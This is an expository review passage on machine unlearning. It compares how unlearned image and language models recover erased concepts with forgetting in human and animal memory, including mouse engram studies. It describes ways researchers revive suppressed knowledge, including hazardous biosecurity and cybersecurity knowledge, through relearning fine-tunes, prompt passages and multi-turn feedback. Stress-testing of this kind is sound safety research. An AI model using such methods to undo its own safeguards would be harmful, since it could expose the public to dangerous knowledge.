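Polowczyk, Polowczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Self-Regeneration*, tested how easily several unlearned image generators could recover a concept from a few example pictures. They call forgetting "short-term" if the concept comes back quickly and "long-term" if it resists. The terms have nothing to do with how long ago the model forgot, and the researchers did not test whether recovery weakens with time. Their measure is

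recovery = (score after relearning − unlearned score) / (original score − unlearned score)

The table shows recovery for two concepts. The last column shows how much each model's ordinary images differed from real photographs after it unlearned nudity. Lower scores are better, and the original model scored 17.

| Method | Nudity recovered | Parachutes recovered | Distance from real images |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
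| ESD | 60% | 81% | 18 |
| SalUn | 8% | 85% | 34 |
| EraseDiff | 7% | 52% | 233 |
| AdvUnlearn | 18% | 4% | 19 |
| ScissorHands | 0% | 0% | 129 |

ScissorHands fits the idea that replacing weights makes forgetting last. It finds the weights most closely tied to the forgotten concept and resets them before repairing the model. The forgotten concepts did not come back, but the method badly damaged the model's other images. EraseDiff did even more damage, yet the model still recovered half of its ability to draw parachutes, so damage does not guarantee lasting forgetting. Durability can also vary by concept within one method, since SalUn's forgetting was long-term for nudity but short-term for parachutes.

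AdvUnlearn is harder to reconcile with the decay prediction. It trains the model to withstand prompts designed to bring the concept back, without wearing down or resetting weights. Yet it resisted relearning while keeping image quality close to the original. Polowczyk and colleagues found that relearning changed the weights by similar amounts in ESD and AdvUnlearn, although ESD recovered much more. They suggest that ESD breaks the link between a word and an intact visual concept, while AdvUnlearn overwrites the concept.

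A simpler explanation is that the relearning procedure may have left AdvUnlearn's changes in place. AdvUnlearn alters the part of the model that processes the prompt, whereas the relearning procedure trained the part that generates the image. The study also had no control model that had never learned the erased content, so some of the recovery in every model could be new learning.

### Copying behaviour into a fresh network

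A developer can also replace the old weights instead of damaging them, for example by distillation, in which a student network copies a teacher's outputs. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, used this method to test whether perfect behaviour is enough for lasting forgetting.

One experiment used a small language model trained on English and Korean, with Korean as the knowledge to remove, and a control trained on English alone. The bilingual model was then trained to imitate the control's outputs on both languages until the two behaved almost identically. A network that started with random weights was trained to imitate the control in the same way.

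All three models now gave nearly the same answers, but when the researchers fine-tuned them on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster than the control. The student that had started from random weights was about as slow as the control. An arithmetic experiment, in which the models had to lose multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction, gave the same result. A model can therefore match a retrained model's behaviour and still keep much of the old knowledge in its weights.

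In practice, developers don't have a perfect control to copy, so Lee, Foote and colleagues next used ordinary unlearned models as teachers. They suppressed Korean with gradient difference, RMU or a method that makes the model's predictions as uncertain as possible, then distilled each unlearned model into a randomly initialized network. In every case the student relearned Korean more slowly than its teacher, and sometimes nearly as slowly as the control.

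The student never learns the unwanted knowledge, so distillation involves neither decay, where an existing association weakens, nor interference, where a competing one blocks it. Similarly, a person learning English from a bilingual teacher who never speaks Korean learns no Korean. The knowledge may be only suppressed in the teacher, but that is enough to keep it from passing to the student.

Training a new network is expensive, so the researchers also tried a compromise called UNDO, which damages the unlearned model's weights and then repairs them by distillation:

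damaged weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + α × β × random weights

In UNDO, setting α to 0 leaves the model unchanged, and setting both α and β to 1 replaces it with a fresh network. More damage made the forgetting more durable, but the model then needed more training to recover. At its strongest, UNDO produced a model that resisted relearning as well as one retrained on perfectly filtered data, with 60–80% of the compute.

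The amount of shrinking mattered much more than the amount of noise, and shrinking alone could work. This fits the single-weight example, where a shrunken trace keeps all its information but makes relearning almost no easier. The repair stage probably matters too, since it rebuilds only what the teacher still does and, as with weight decay on the retain set, abilities that get no practice stay weak.

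The evidence is weaker for hazardous knowledge. On WMDP, Lee, Foote and colleagues shrank the weights of a language model by a quarter before repairing it. This slowed relearning in biosecurity and cybersecurity but lowered general knowledge scores by about 5%, and some rival methods offered a similar trade-off between lasting forgetting and general ability. The researchers blame insufficient repair, because they used only a tiny fraction as much text as the original training. A developer with more data and computing power might do better, but they did not show this.

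### Leaving the knowledge out of training

The most direct way to avoid reversible forgetting is never to teach the material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion weights after removing documents related to biological threats. Their stronger filter removed 8–9% of documents, and even their more elaborate filter added less than 1% to the computation used in training.

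The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of text related to the missing subject. Earlier safeguards, added after training, usually failed within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles did not raise the filtered models' scores on the subject, but it quickly undid circuit breakers. O'Brien and colleagues found no loss of unrelated abilities.

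They also found a weakness in the usual way of measuring such knowledge. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP's biosecurity questions, far above chance. They therefore kept only questions that other models could not answer from the options alone, and in a second test scored each answer without showing the model the alternatives. On that second test, the filtered models performed at chance before any fine-tuning.

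Filtering, like distillation into a random network, involves neither decay nor interference, because there is no old association to weaken or block. The filtered model is in effect the never-learned control, used as the final product. Developers can't apply filtering to an existing model without training again, and a filtered model can still use dangerous information in its prompt.

O'Brien and colleagues also tested a competitor in the psychologists' sense by adding documents about biological threats to the training data, which another model had rewritten with false information. These documents seemed to slow relearning slightly, but they had no convincing benefit over filtering alone, and training on them often raised the filtered models' test scores. The researchers suspect that the documents made the models better at exploiting clues in the questions. The errors in the documents were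 also scattered and did not form a coherent set of false beliefs, so they may have been a poor test of what a strong competitor could do.

Removing whole documents can also discard harmless text. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. For the same loss of medical ability, this reduced ability in biology less than removing documents did. At 1.8 billion weights, an unfiltered model could predict medical text as well as the token-filtered model with a seven-thousandth of the computing power, and as well as the document-filtered model with about a thirtieth. Both kinds of filtering became more effective in larger models, and the token-filtered models were ten times as resistant to fine-tuning as models treated with a leading unlearning method.

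### Suppression can outlast ignorance

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, found that a model can be made harder to teach a subject than one that never learned it, which suggests that lasting forgetting depends on more than the absence of knowledge. They filtered medical documents from the training data and, at regular intervals during training, used gradient ascent on some of the removed documents to make the model worse at predicting them. They then counted how many tokens of medical text each model needed before it could predict such text as well as a model trained on unfiltered data.

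| Method | Smallest model (113 million weights) | Largest model (1.03 billion weights) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Document filtering | 130,000 | 100,000 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 170,000 | 150,000 |
| Token filtering | 160,000 | 230,000 |
| Document filtering with suppression during training | 390,000 | 2,090,000 |

The largest model with suppression needed about 20 times as much medical text as the model with filtering alone. Suppression made this model slightly worse at predicting general text, and the model also did somewhat worse on biology questions. Applying RMU after training added far less resistance, so the timing of suppression seems to matter as well as the method.

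Under interference theory, relearning can be slower than first learning, because a model that never learned the material has no suppression to overcome. The theory doesn't explain why suppression lasts so much better when it happens throughout training. The advantage over token filtering was also limited, because the two kinds of model reached similar results on medical questions after more fine-tuning.

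The filtered models in this experiment caught up after training on far less text than O'Brien and colleagues' models had withstood. But the two studies measured different things. A model can get better at predicting medical articles by picking up their style and vocabulary, which is probably much easier than learning specific facts about biological threats.

Rosati and colleagues question the Deep Ignorance result. The same function can often be written with different sets of weights, just as 2 × 6 and 3 × 4 give the same product. Two such versions give identical answers but can learn at different speeds, because training acts on the individual weights. When the researchers rewrote the filtered model in this way, it learned its training questions about as well as the unfiltered model did in the same number of steps. When they rewrote the unfiltered model instead, it learned more slowly than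 the filtered one.

They conclude that filtering may provide little or no resistance once researchers allow for these differences, which seems too strong. On questions outside the relearning data, the rewritten filtered model scored 54% and the unfiltered model 60%, though each was run only three times and the results varied. The fine-tuning was also much shorter than the 10,000 steps in the original study, and scores in this range are hard to interpret because picking the longest answer can score 46%.

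The result for the unfiltered model is stronger evidence against using relearning speed to measure forgetting. Rewriting its weights lowered its score after fine-tuning on those held-out questions from 60% to 43%, slightly below the filtered model's original 45%. Yet the rewritten model had lost no knowledge, and before fine-tuning it gave exactly the same answers as the original unfiltered model.

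## Can text in the prompt bring back what was unlearned?

Text in the prompt often helps an unlearned model answer correctly, but it is unclear how much of that help comes from knowledge the model still had. A passage can cue information still stored in the weights, much as category headings helped students in Tulving and Pearlstone's experiment recall more words. It can also supply the answer itself, which would work even on a model that had never learned it.

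### Reminding and supplying

The distinction matters for retrieval-augmented generation, a common way of running a language model. When a user asks a question, software searches a collection of documents and adds related passages to the prompt, without changing the model's weights.

Suppose a developer has made a model forget that the World Health Organization began in 1948. Software then adds a passage to the prompt about the organisation's offices in Geneva and its campaign against smallpox, and the model now answers "1948". Unless it guessed, the date came from its weights. This would suggest that the old association survived and a new cue bypassed whatever was blocking it, as interference theory predicts. But if the passage states the date, the model only has to read it, and its answer is not evidence about interference. A passage that mentions a fiftieth anniversary in 1998 falls in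 between, because the model could work out the date from it.

A passage that states the answer may even help a model that never learned it more than a model that unlearned it. In the earlier example with ten possible years, suppose the passage adds 6 points to the score of "1948". In a model that never learned the date, the probability of "1948" rises from 10% to 98%. In a model that still has the date at full strength but also has a competing answer with a score of 9, it reaches 88%. If unlearning erased the date and left the competing answer in place, it reaches only 5%.

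Developers also have to deal with the model's weights and the documents in the search collection separately, because changing one does not change the other. The survey *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point and recommends testing a system both with and without retrieval.

Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, argue that unlearning cannot control what a model does if users can put the missing knowledge in the prompt. Their example is a model that knows a cat has ears, eyes and a tail, a tiger is a big striped cat, and a zebra is big, striped and gallops. A developer removes the concept of a tiger perfectly. The model still needs "big" and "striped" for zebras, so a user can define a tiger in one sentence and the model can reason about tigers again. In symbols,

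M(X) ≈ M̂(prompt + X)

where M is the original model, M̂ is the unlearned one and X stands for questions about the forbidden subject.

The argument applies even to exact unlearning, because a model never trained on anything about tigers could use the same definition. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers must also filter a model's inputs and outputs, though they expect filters to have limits too. They report no experiments. For hazardous knowledge, how much their argument matters in practice depends on how much information the user has to supply. O'Brien and colleagues note that someone who can search for the missing information could also read it without a model's help.

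Shumailov and colleagues define "ununlearning" to include knowledge that the model never learned. Their argument is therefore about supplying knowledge in the prompt, and it would hold whether unlearning erased the old associations or only blocked them.

### When the answer is in the prompt

O'Brien and colleagues tested this with the models they had trained on filtered data. They produced multiple-choice questions from 1,000 abstracts of biology papers, designed so that a non-expert would find them hard without the abstract but trivial with it. The filtered models did well when the abstract was in the prompt, while models treated with circuit breakers did badly even with the abstract. So models that had never learned the subject could use the text better than models that had learned it and then had it suppressed.

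Peng, Afshar and colleagues (2025), in *Forget to Know, Remember to Use*, found a similar problem with harmless facts. They made two models forget some of the invented authors in TOFU and then asked about those authors, with and without a passage that contained the answer. Given a passage stating that an author called Hina Ameen grew up in Karachi, the model unlearned with NPO answered Tokyo, and the one unlearned with RMU produced gibberish.

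Peng and colleagues then added a third term to the training objective:

total loss = forget loss + λ × retain loss + μ × context loss

The context loss measures how far the model's predictions differ from the original model's when the passage is in the prompt. The table gives the share of answers from Gemma-2B, the smaller of the two models, that another language model judged correct.

| Method | No passage | With passage | No passage, context loss added | With passage, context loss added |
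|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| NPO | 19% | 81% | 25% | 98% |
| RMU | 0% | 0% | 1% | 99% |
| UNDIAL | 39% | 82% | 38% | 98% |

RMU also scrambles the model's internal states when the forgotten material is in the prompt, so the model's failure to recover that material is not evidence that it was erased. NPO makes the old answer less likely, and this effect can persist when the question comes with new text. Hulbert and Anderson reported a similar inhibition in people, who had trouble producing a suppressed word even when given a new cue.

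With the context loss, the RMU model went from 1% without the passage to 99% with it. This increase doesn't show that the model recovered what it had unlearned, because any model that could read the passage should do about as well.

### Hints that leave out the answer

Even models that haven't undergone unlearning can fail to recall facts they know when asked some questions. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) tested 13 language models on facts from Wikipedia and found that the strongest had stored more than 95% of the facts. Recall failures were concentrated on rare facts and on questions that reversed the usual direction of a fact. Letting a model reason before answering improved recall, and a hint in the prompt could plausibly do the same for an unlearned fact that is still stored.

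Researchers have tried this with Harry Potter. *Who's Harry Potter?* (2023) trained a model to forget the books, then gave it related passages to continue and scored how familiar with the books its continuations were. *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (2024) put a one-paragraph summary of the series in the prompt. To get the top mark, a model had to give details unique to the books and absent from the prompt. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) put either a summary or the first ten lines of the first book in the prompt.

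The scoring rule distinguishes fairly well between text that revives unlearned knowledge and text that supplies the answer, since a model could hardly infer an unmentioned character's name from a summary. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (Pan and Wang, 2026) cites *Eight Methods* as evidence that a small amount of text in the prompt can restore unlearned knowledge.

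Other designs make it harder to tell whether a prompt brings back old knowledge or supplies it again. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) compares the effects of adding passages from the forget set, the retain set and Wikipedia. Passages from the forget set may contain the answers, so a gain from retain-set or Wikipedia passages would be better evidence that old knowledge had come back. *Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models* (2026) uses unlearned models as simulated pupils, with a second language model as their coach. A good coach could teach the same material to a model that had never been trained on it, so improvement alone would not show that any old knowledge had survived.

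### Asking the model to think again

In their own experiments, Pan and Wang tested versions of Llama-3-8B and Zephyr-7B that had unlearned the biosecurity part of WMDP. Each model answered a multiple-choice question, then tried again under one of three conditions. In the first, they told the model when its answer was wrong. In the second, they also prevented it from giving the same answer again. In the third, they asked it to reconsider without saying whether it had been right. The table shows accuracy for Llama.

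| Model | First answer | Told of errors | Told of errors, first answer excluded | Asked to reconsider |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original | 66.9% | 83.0% | 83.1% | 65.5% |
| Gradient ascent | 25.0% | 59.2% | 75.7% | 41.5% |
| NPO with training on retained data | 25.4% | 70.9% | 70.9% | 52.8% |
| RMU | 26.9% | 31.9% | 53.8% | 26.8% |

Telling a model that its answer is wrong gives it information. A model that guesses gets 25% right at first. If it then guesses among the three remaining options on the other 75%, its total rises to

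25% + 75% × 1/3 = 50%

RMU's 53.8% is therefore close to chance. The gradient ascent model did much better, getting 68% of its second attempts right, compared with 33% for guessing. But 33% is too low a baseline, because a model that knows no biology can still use clues such as the length of the options.

The request to reconsider is a cleaner test because it gives no information about the answer. It doubled the NPO model's score but did not raise the original model's. Zephyr's gain with the same method was smaller, from 25.5% to 36.6%.

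But the low first scores may partly reflect a general inability to answer questions. Before any conversation, the Llama model unlearned with NPO scored 30% on MMLU, compared with 57% for the original. In Pan and Wang's dialogue experiment, six of the 14 unlearned models scored exactly 24.67% under at least one condition, probably because they gave the same letter every time. A second prompt could stop a model from repeating one letter and let it use clues in the options, even if unlearning had removed its knowledge of the subject.

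The dialogue experiment shows why this matters. Before each test question, the models answered five others and received feedback, including the correct answer when they were wrong. The earlier questions were about either biosecurity or sociology, and were either multiple-choice or open-ended. The largest gains were modest:

- One version of Llama, unlearned with NPO, rose from 25.8% to 33.0% after multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, but also to 33.4% after multiple-choice questions on sociology.
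- The corresponding version of Zephyr rose from 25.0% to 35.0% after multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, but only to 26.1% after those on sociology. Open-ended questions on either subject did not help.

Pan and Wang interpret these gains as suppressed knowledge resurfacing. For Llama, a general recovery is at least as likely, because the sociology conversation also raised its MMLU score from 28.4% to 36.9%. Zephyr's result seems to fit their interpretation better, since it depended on the subject as well as the format, although Zephyr's MMLU score also rose by about 5 percentage points after the same biosecurity conversation.

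RMU resisted recovery better in these tests, but Pan and Wang attribute this to rigidity more than erasure. When told its answer was wrong, the Llama version changed it only 18% of the time, while the original model almost always did. After a conversation about biosecurity, the RMU version's MMLU score fell from 55% to 23%. As in Peng and colleagues' experiment, text about the forgotten subject seems to have stopped the model from working properly. Stronger gradient ascent and NPO also reduced recovery, but made the models less likely to change their answers.

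### The missing control

To test whether text in the prompt helps a model recall unlearned material or supplies that material itself, researchers would need to give the same text to the unlearned model and to a control model that never learned the material. The unlearned model's score minus the control's would be the excess recovery, as in a relearning test.

If a hint that omits the date raises recall of "1948" to 70% in the unlearned model while the control model stays at 10%, the excess recovery is 60 percentage points. If the prompt states the date, both models should do well and the difference should be small. A third prompt of the same length on another subject would show whether unrelated text also helps the unlearned model answer normally again. A negative result means little unless the unlearned model can still use information in a prompt.

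Pan and Wang did not test a never-learned control, and Peng and colleagues compared the unlearned model's use of passages only with the original model's. O'Brien and colleagues came closest to testing such a control when they put 16 example questions and answers, none of them from the test, in the prompts of both filtered and circuit-broken models. The circuit-broken models still scored lower than the filtered ones on multiple-choice questions, so there was no sign that the examples had restored unlearned knowledge. But circuit breakers also interfere with the model's processing of the prompt, which could have hidden an effect.

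No published study seems to have made the full comparison with an unlearned language model. Invented authors would be an easy place to start, because any model that has not trained on them can serve as the control. Attempts to extract forgotten material with specially written prompts also need a control model that has not trained on that material.

### Interference inside the prompt

Items in a prompt can also interfere with one another, even if the model learned none of them in training. When a language model predicts a word, a mechanism called attention weights some earlier words more than others, and it can give too much weight to the wrong ones.

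In *Aspects of human memory and Large Language Models*, Janik (2023) gave GPT-J, a model with about six billion weights, lists of facts such as "Paul has a guitar". Repeating "Humpty Dumpty" between the list and the question slowly reduced recall. Ten additional facts reduced it more, especially if they were about the same people, although none contradicted the original list. Janik compares the repeated filler to decay, but the filler adds text to the prompt and does not make any stored trace fade.

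Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, tested direct competition between old and new values. Their prompts contained a stream of updates to 46 categories. The entry for "visual art", for example, might change from Braque to Pollock and then to Basquiat. The models had to give the latest value for each category, which is a test of proactive interference. As the number of updates per category rose from 3 to 400, accuracy fell roughly as

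accuracy ≈ a − b × log(number of updates)

so each doubling cost about the same number of percentage points. Most errors were outdated values from the same category, although under the heaviest loads models increasingly gave values that had never appeared.

With the prompt length fixed, one Llama 4 model was almost perfect when it had to report two categories but scored below 5% when it had to report all 46, so a longer prompt was not the main cause of the errors. Telling models to ignore the earlier values helped only slightly. Wang and Sun contrast these results with those of people, whose recall usually levels off as outdated items accumulate.

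Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, used similar streams to compare both directions of interference in 39 models. They asked the models for either the first value in a category, which measures retroactive interference, or the latest, which measures proactive interference. Average accuracy started at about 94% for both. With 300 values per category, it fell to 25% for the first value and 3% for the latest.

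Proactive interference was stronger in every model, the opposite of the usual result in people. The human result varies, though. Chattaraj and Raj note that extensive earlier practice can make proactive interference stronger, and in Cox and colleagues' experiments the older responses intruded more after a day.

The difference varied greatly between models. On a scale with a maximum of about 188, OpenAI's o1 scored 186 for resisting retroactive interference and 22 for resisting proactive interference, while Claude 4.5 Opus scored 178 and 170. Some scores need checking, because GPT-5 has the same retroactive score as o1 even though it recalled only 38% of first values under the heaviest load and o1 recalled 100%. Wang and Sun found that larger models resisted proactive interference better, but Chattaraj and Raj found almost no relationship between size and resistance.

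Chattaraj and Raj suggest that early words have an advantage because the model can use them when processing every later word, but they did not test this by examining attention directly. They also suggest that new values partly overwrite earlier ones inside smaller models. This is hard to reconcile with how these models process text, because the internal states for a word depend only on that word and the words before it, so a later update cannot change them. The first value remains intact in the prompt and in the states the model computed from it, and the difficulty is in selecting it.

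Interference in a prompt therefore adds a competitor without weakening the original. Unlearning changes the weights, and may damage the old association as well as train a competitor. A model that reports Braque instead of Basquiat has failed to use information that is still in its prompt. We can learn little from this error about whether another model's weights still contain a fact that is absent from that model's prompt.

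## How does forgetting in brains differ from forgetting in networks?

Brains keep changing after they learn something, whereas a network's saved weights stay the same until someone retrains them. Brains also stabilise new memories over several hours, and nobody can copy a brain. Most of these differences make unlearned knowledge easier to recover from a network than research on people and animals would suggest. However, both brains and networks can keep the basis of a memory they no longer express.

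### Switching on a memory with light

Neuroscientists call the physical trace of a memory an engram. Engram cells are neurons that are active while an animal learns something and that evoke the memory if they become active again. To label them in mice, researchers use a gene called *Fos*, which neurons turn on when they have been active. They modify the mice so that any neuron that turns on *Fos* during a chosen period also makes a protein that responds to light. Light from an optical fibre in the brain then makes the labelled cells fire or silences them, depending on which protein the researchers chose.

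The review *Engram neurons* applies Tulving and Pearlstone's distinction between available and accessible memories to engrams, so that a memory is unavailable only if its engram has degraded completely. Behavioural tests can miss a surviving engram, but activating its cells directly with light can reveal a memory that ordinary cues do not retrieve.

### Forgotten memories that come back

Mice normally explore a new object for longer than one they remember. O'Leary, Bruckner and colleagues (2024) used this habit to study forgetting in *Natural forgetting reversibly modulates engram expression*. A day after seeing a pair of objects, mice preferred a new one, but after two weeks they explored old and new objects equally. They still had a similar number of engram cells, though fewer of these became active during the test. Activating the cells with light just before the two-week test restored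 the mice's preference for the new object.

A natural reminder also worked. Mice that spent five minutes with the original objects an hour before the test recognised them. Five minutes was too short to create the memory, since mice that had never seen the objects before showed no sign of remembering them an hour after the same exposure. These mice served as a never-learned control. As with savings in people, the reminder could still have strengthened a faint trace. The light experiment is harder to explain that way, because the light did not re-expose the mice to the objects.

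After two weeks, however, the surviving engram's cells had fewer and smaller spines, the tiny projections through which neurons receive signals. *Can Forgetting Be Due to Changes in Engram Cell Plasticity?* (Gisquet-Verrier, 2022) describes a proposal by Ryan and Frankland that would explain this. They propose that forgetting is a reversible weakening of the connections between engram cells, which makes the cells harder to reach. If they are right, a weakened association can be the same thing as an inaccessible one.

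O'Leary and colleagues did not deliberately interfere with the mice's memory, but the same laboratory did in *Adaptive Expression of Engrams by Retroactive Interference* (Autore, O'Leary and colleagues, 2023). After getting used to two rooms, mice spent ten minutes with a pair of objects in room A. An hour later, some then encountered a different pair in room B. The next day, all the mice returned to room A, which now held one object from its original pair and one from room B. Mice that had skipped the session in room B spent more time with the object from room B, while the others explored both objects equally.

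Other mice tested in room B had no trouble, so only the earlier memory was impaired. In the mice that failed in room A, the engram cells for room B responded more during the test than those for room A. Interference theory would predict this if the second memory was competing with the first. Autore and colleagues then tried several ways to restore the first memory.

| Experience before the test in room A | Misplaced object recognised? |
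|---|---|
| None | No |
| Original objects in room A, minutes before | Yes |
| Original objects in room A, a day before | No |
| Original objects alone | No |
| Room A alone | No |
| Original objects, with light on the engram cells for room A | Yes |

Light could evidently substitute for the room. The brief reminder gave only temporary access to the memory and could also alter it. When the reminder paired the wrong objects with room A, the mice later behaved as if that pairing were correct.

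In a second experiment, mice received shocks in a room and then spent two hours in a cage full of things to explore. The next day they froze less in the room than mice that had been returned straight to their home cages. Shining light on the engram cells made the mice that had explored freeze in a neutral place, and in a further test the light had about the same effect on mice with and without interference. This suggests that much of the fear association survived, although a comparison of two groups of 12 mice could miss a moderate loss.

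Forgotten memories can also survive from infancy. In *Immune activation state modulates infant engram expression across development*, Power, Stewart and colleagues (2023) gave 17-day-old mice shocks in a room. The mice feared the room a day later but not after eight days, whereas mice shocked as adults still feared it then. Once the infant mice had grown up, shining light on the brain cells labelled during the shocks made the mice freeze in a different room. The light didn't have this effect on mice that had been in the first room as infants without being shocked.

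Power and colleagues also labelled the cells that were active while infant mice explored a harmless room. When the mice were adults, the researchers used light to activate those cells while giving shocks in a different place. The mice later froze in the room from their infancy without light stimulation, but not in another room. The researchers call this permanent reinstatement of a lost memory. The result shows that the memory of the room had lasted, although the fear was new.

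These three studies come from Tomás Ryan's laboratory at Trinity College Dublin, and most of their groups had about ten mice. The review *Engram cell vulnerability in neurodegeneration* warns that light also affects neurons outside the engram, so activating the engram may not fully explain an improvement in memory. Failing to evoke a memory with light also doesn't prove that the memory is gone. In one part of the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory, Power and colleagues could evoke the infant memory with four pulses of light a second but not with 20.

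Other experiments also suggest that a forgotten memory can remain stored. In *Restoring access to long-term social recognition memories disrupted by sleep deprivation*, shining light on labelled cells seemed to restore mice's memory of another mouse for at least two days. In *Forgotten memory storage and retrieval in Drosophila*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) tested how long a hidden memory lasts in fruit flies. They paired a smell with a 90-volt shock once, which normally produces a memory that disappears within a day. Retraining with a 30-volt shock, too weak to teach untrained flies much, brought the memory back after two, six or eight days, but not after 20. The hidden trace had apparently faded by then, so a memory can first become inaccessible and later be lost.

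### When forgetting damages the memory

Synapses are the junctions between neurons. Many are stronger when the receiving neuron has more AMPA receptors, proteins that respond to a chemical signal from the other cell. Learning adds receptors, and forgetting can remove them. Awasthi, Ramachandran and Ahmed (2018), in *Synaptotagmin-3 drives AMPA receptor endocytosis, depression of synapse strength, and forgetting*, studied mice that learned where to escape from a pool of water and then had to learn a new position. Normal mice remove receptors from the synapses that supported the first position, and forget it. Mice without the protein synaptotagmin-3 cannot remove these receptors, and they keep remembering the first position. This looks like associative weakening, since new learning weakens the old connections.

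Signals inside the brain also contribute to forgetting that seems to come from time alone. *Forgetting of long-term memory requires activation of NMDA receptors* reports that drugs preserved memories of where objects were by blocking any of three steps in a chain of calcium signals. If those memories had worn away on their own, blocking a signal should not have preserved them. Researchers call such processes active forgetting.

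The best-known molecule involved is Rac1, which helps reshape the internal scaffolding of cells and so can change their synapses. *Neural, Cellular and Molecular Mechanisms of Active Forgetting* (Medina, 2018), a review, describes mice that normally remembered an object for one to three days. When Rac1 was permanently active in the hippocampus, the memory lasted less than a day, and inhibiting Rac1 extended it to as many as five days. O'Leary and colleagues also slowed and sped up forgetting with drugs that acted on Rac1.

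Medina accepts that a mechanism causes forgetting only if blocking it makes a memory last longer, stimulating it causes forgetting, and neither effect comes from changing how well the animal learned in the first place. In 2018, only a few mechanisms in flies and one in rats fully met this standard, and Medina considered the role of Rac1 in rodents controversial.

Active forgetting does not always erase a memory. *Active forgetting and neuropsychiatric diseases* (Berry, Guhle and Davis, 2024) describes it as degrading or masking the memory trace. In flies, activating certain dopamine-releasing neurons can temporarily suppress a long-term memory without changing its measurable trace. In mice, O'Leary and colleagues prevented forgetting by inhibiting Rac1, and in the same task they used light to restore a memory that had been forgotten. Forgetting that depends on Rac1 may therefore also be reversible.

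O'Leary and colleagues describe forgetting with the same learning rule that Paskewitz and colleagues used for extinction. Each time a mouse expects the objects and does not find them, the strength of the association changes as follows:

new strength = (1 − α) × old strength

O'Leary and colleagues estimated α at 0.07 for mice in ordinary cages and 0.01 for mice given the Rac1 inhibitor. If a mouse made one update a day, the association would keep 36% of its strength after two weeks without the inhibitor and 87% with it. They interpret the fall in strength as a loss of access, but the rule has only one number for strength, so it would describe a fading trace equally well.

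### Interference while a memory is still forming

A brain stabilises a new memory through consolidation, which depends partly on making new proteins. In *Contamination of Engram Coactivity Networks During Forgetting*, An, Yang and Wang (2026) found that interference mattered only during consolidation. Mice learned the positions of two objects and later spent half an hour in an unfamiliar place full of toys. Those that went there within two hours of learning failed to notice the next day that one object had moved, while those that went after four hours remembered. Similarly, a drug that stops protein production destroyed the memory when mice received it one hour after learning, but not four hours after.

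Visiting the toys before learning did not harm memory, so the interference was retroactive. Retroactive interference is usually stronger than proactive interference in people, but weaker in language models' prompts.

An and colleagues recorded which cells in the hippocampus were active and linked any two that were active within the same second. In mice that stayed in their home cage, 48% of the links from the learning session reappeared at the test. Significantly fewer reappeared in mice that had explored soon after learning. In those mice, cells that had responded to the toys joined the densely connected core of the memory's network, whereas after late exploration such cells stayed at its edges. When the researchers silenced the hippocampus during early exploration, the mice kept the memory.

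An and colleagues conclude that early interference disrupts the memory itself. Links from the learning session were already less active during the early exploration, long before the test, which supports this conclusion. But the changes at the test could also have occurred because the mice retrieved the wrong memory, which would activate different cells too. An and colleagues did not try to restore the memory with light or a reminder.

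Timing probably isn't the whole explanation. Autore and colleagues' mice were shown the competing objects an hour after learning, well within the vulnerable period, and light still brought back the first memory. The tasks also differed: half an hour among many new toys may be more damaging than ten minutes with two objects. Early interference can cause forgetting that later interference does not, but researchers don't yet know when it damages a memory rather than just hiding it.

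### Time and frozen weights

Time alone changes a brain. Berry and colleagues report that between 15% and 60% of connections in the adult cortex form or disappear within a month, depending on the type of neuron. The review *Memory persistence* describes passive forgetting as the dismantling of memories through the turnover of their molecules.

A network's saved weights do not change over time. If a model answers "1948" with a probability of 1.8% today, it will do the same in ten years, given the same weights and prompt. Spontaneous recovery after a delay therefore has no direct counterpart in networks, and in this respect recovery is less likely than the human theory suggests.

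The same permanence makes deliberate recovery more likely. The hidden memory in Wang and colleagues' flies could not be recovered after 20 days, but hidden knowledge in a model has no such time limit. Someone who saves the weights can try again years later with better methods. The nearest equivalent to the passage of time is further training, during which old facts can return as the shift that hid them shrinks.

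### No separate period of consolidation

In An and colleagues' mice, a memory was safe from the same interference after four hours. Ordinary network training has no similar process that protects a weight once it has changed, so the next training step can alter a weight that has been stable for months as easily as one that just changed.

Unlearning can damage a fact however long ago the model learned it, so recovery could be less likely than it would be for a well-established human memory. But the response that a developer trains over the old answer is also unprotected. It remains as easy to undo as when it was first trained, whereas a person's newly learned response would stabilise within hours or days.

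In networks, repetition may partly substitute for consolidation. That might explain why facts from pretraining were easier to recover than recently taught birthdays in Deeb and Roger's experiments, and why suppression lasted longer in Glarou and Jaggi's models when it recurred throughout training. Hazardous knowledge comes from long pretraining and unlearning is usually brief, so the lack of consolidation probably makes such knowledge easier to recover.

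### Many facts in the same weights

Memories in brains also overlap, but each uses a limited set of cells. In flies, a smell activates only a few of the roughly 2,000 neurons on each side of the main memory centre. Training a language model on any fact changes many weights that other facts also use. A single shift in those weights can hide a large group of facts, and retraining on a few of them can recover the rest.

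Autore and colleagues' mice had to experience the original objects and the original room together before they remembered. Models have needed much less specific reminders, recovering facts about one subject after relearning facts about others. Estimates based on research into the recall of individual memories would therefore understate how far recovery can spread through a network.

Shared weights make recovery more likely after brief unlearning. They make it less likely as training continues and erosion accumulates, because reversing a shared shift does not repair the erosion that Palit and colleagues measured.

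### Forgetting on purpose

People can deliberately suppress a memory. Berry and colleagues describe experiments in which volunteers learn pairs of words, then repeatedly see one word of a pair while trying not to think of the other. They later recall the suppressed words less often. But most forgetting is a by-product of learning other things or of ordinary life. Machine unlearning has a chosen target, and at each step a developer can calculate how changing each weight would affect the unwanted answer.

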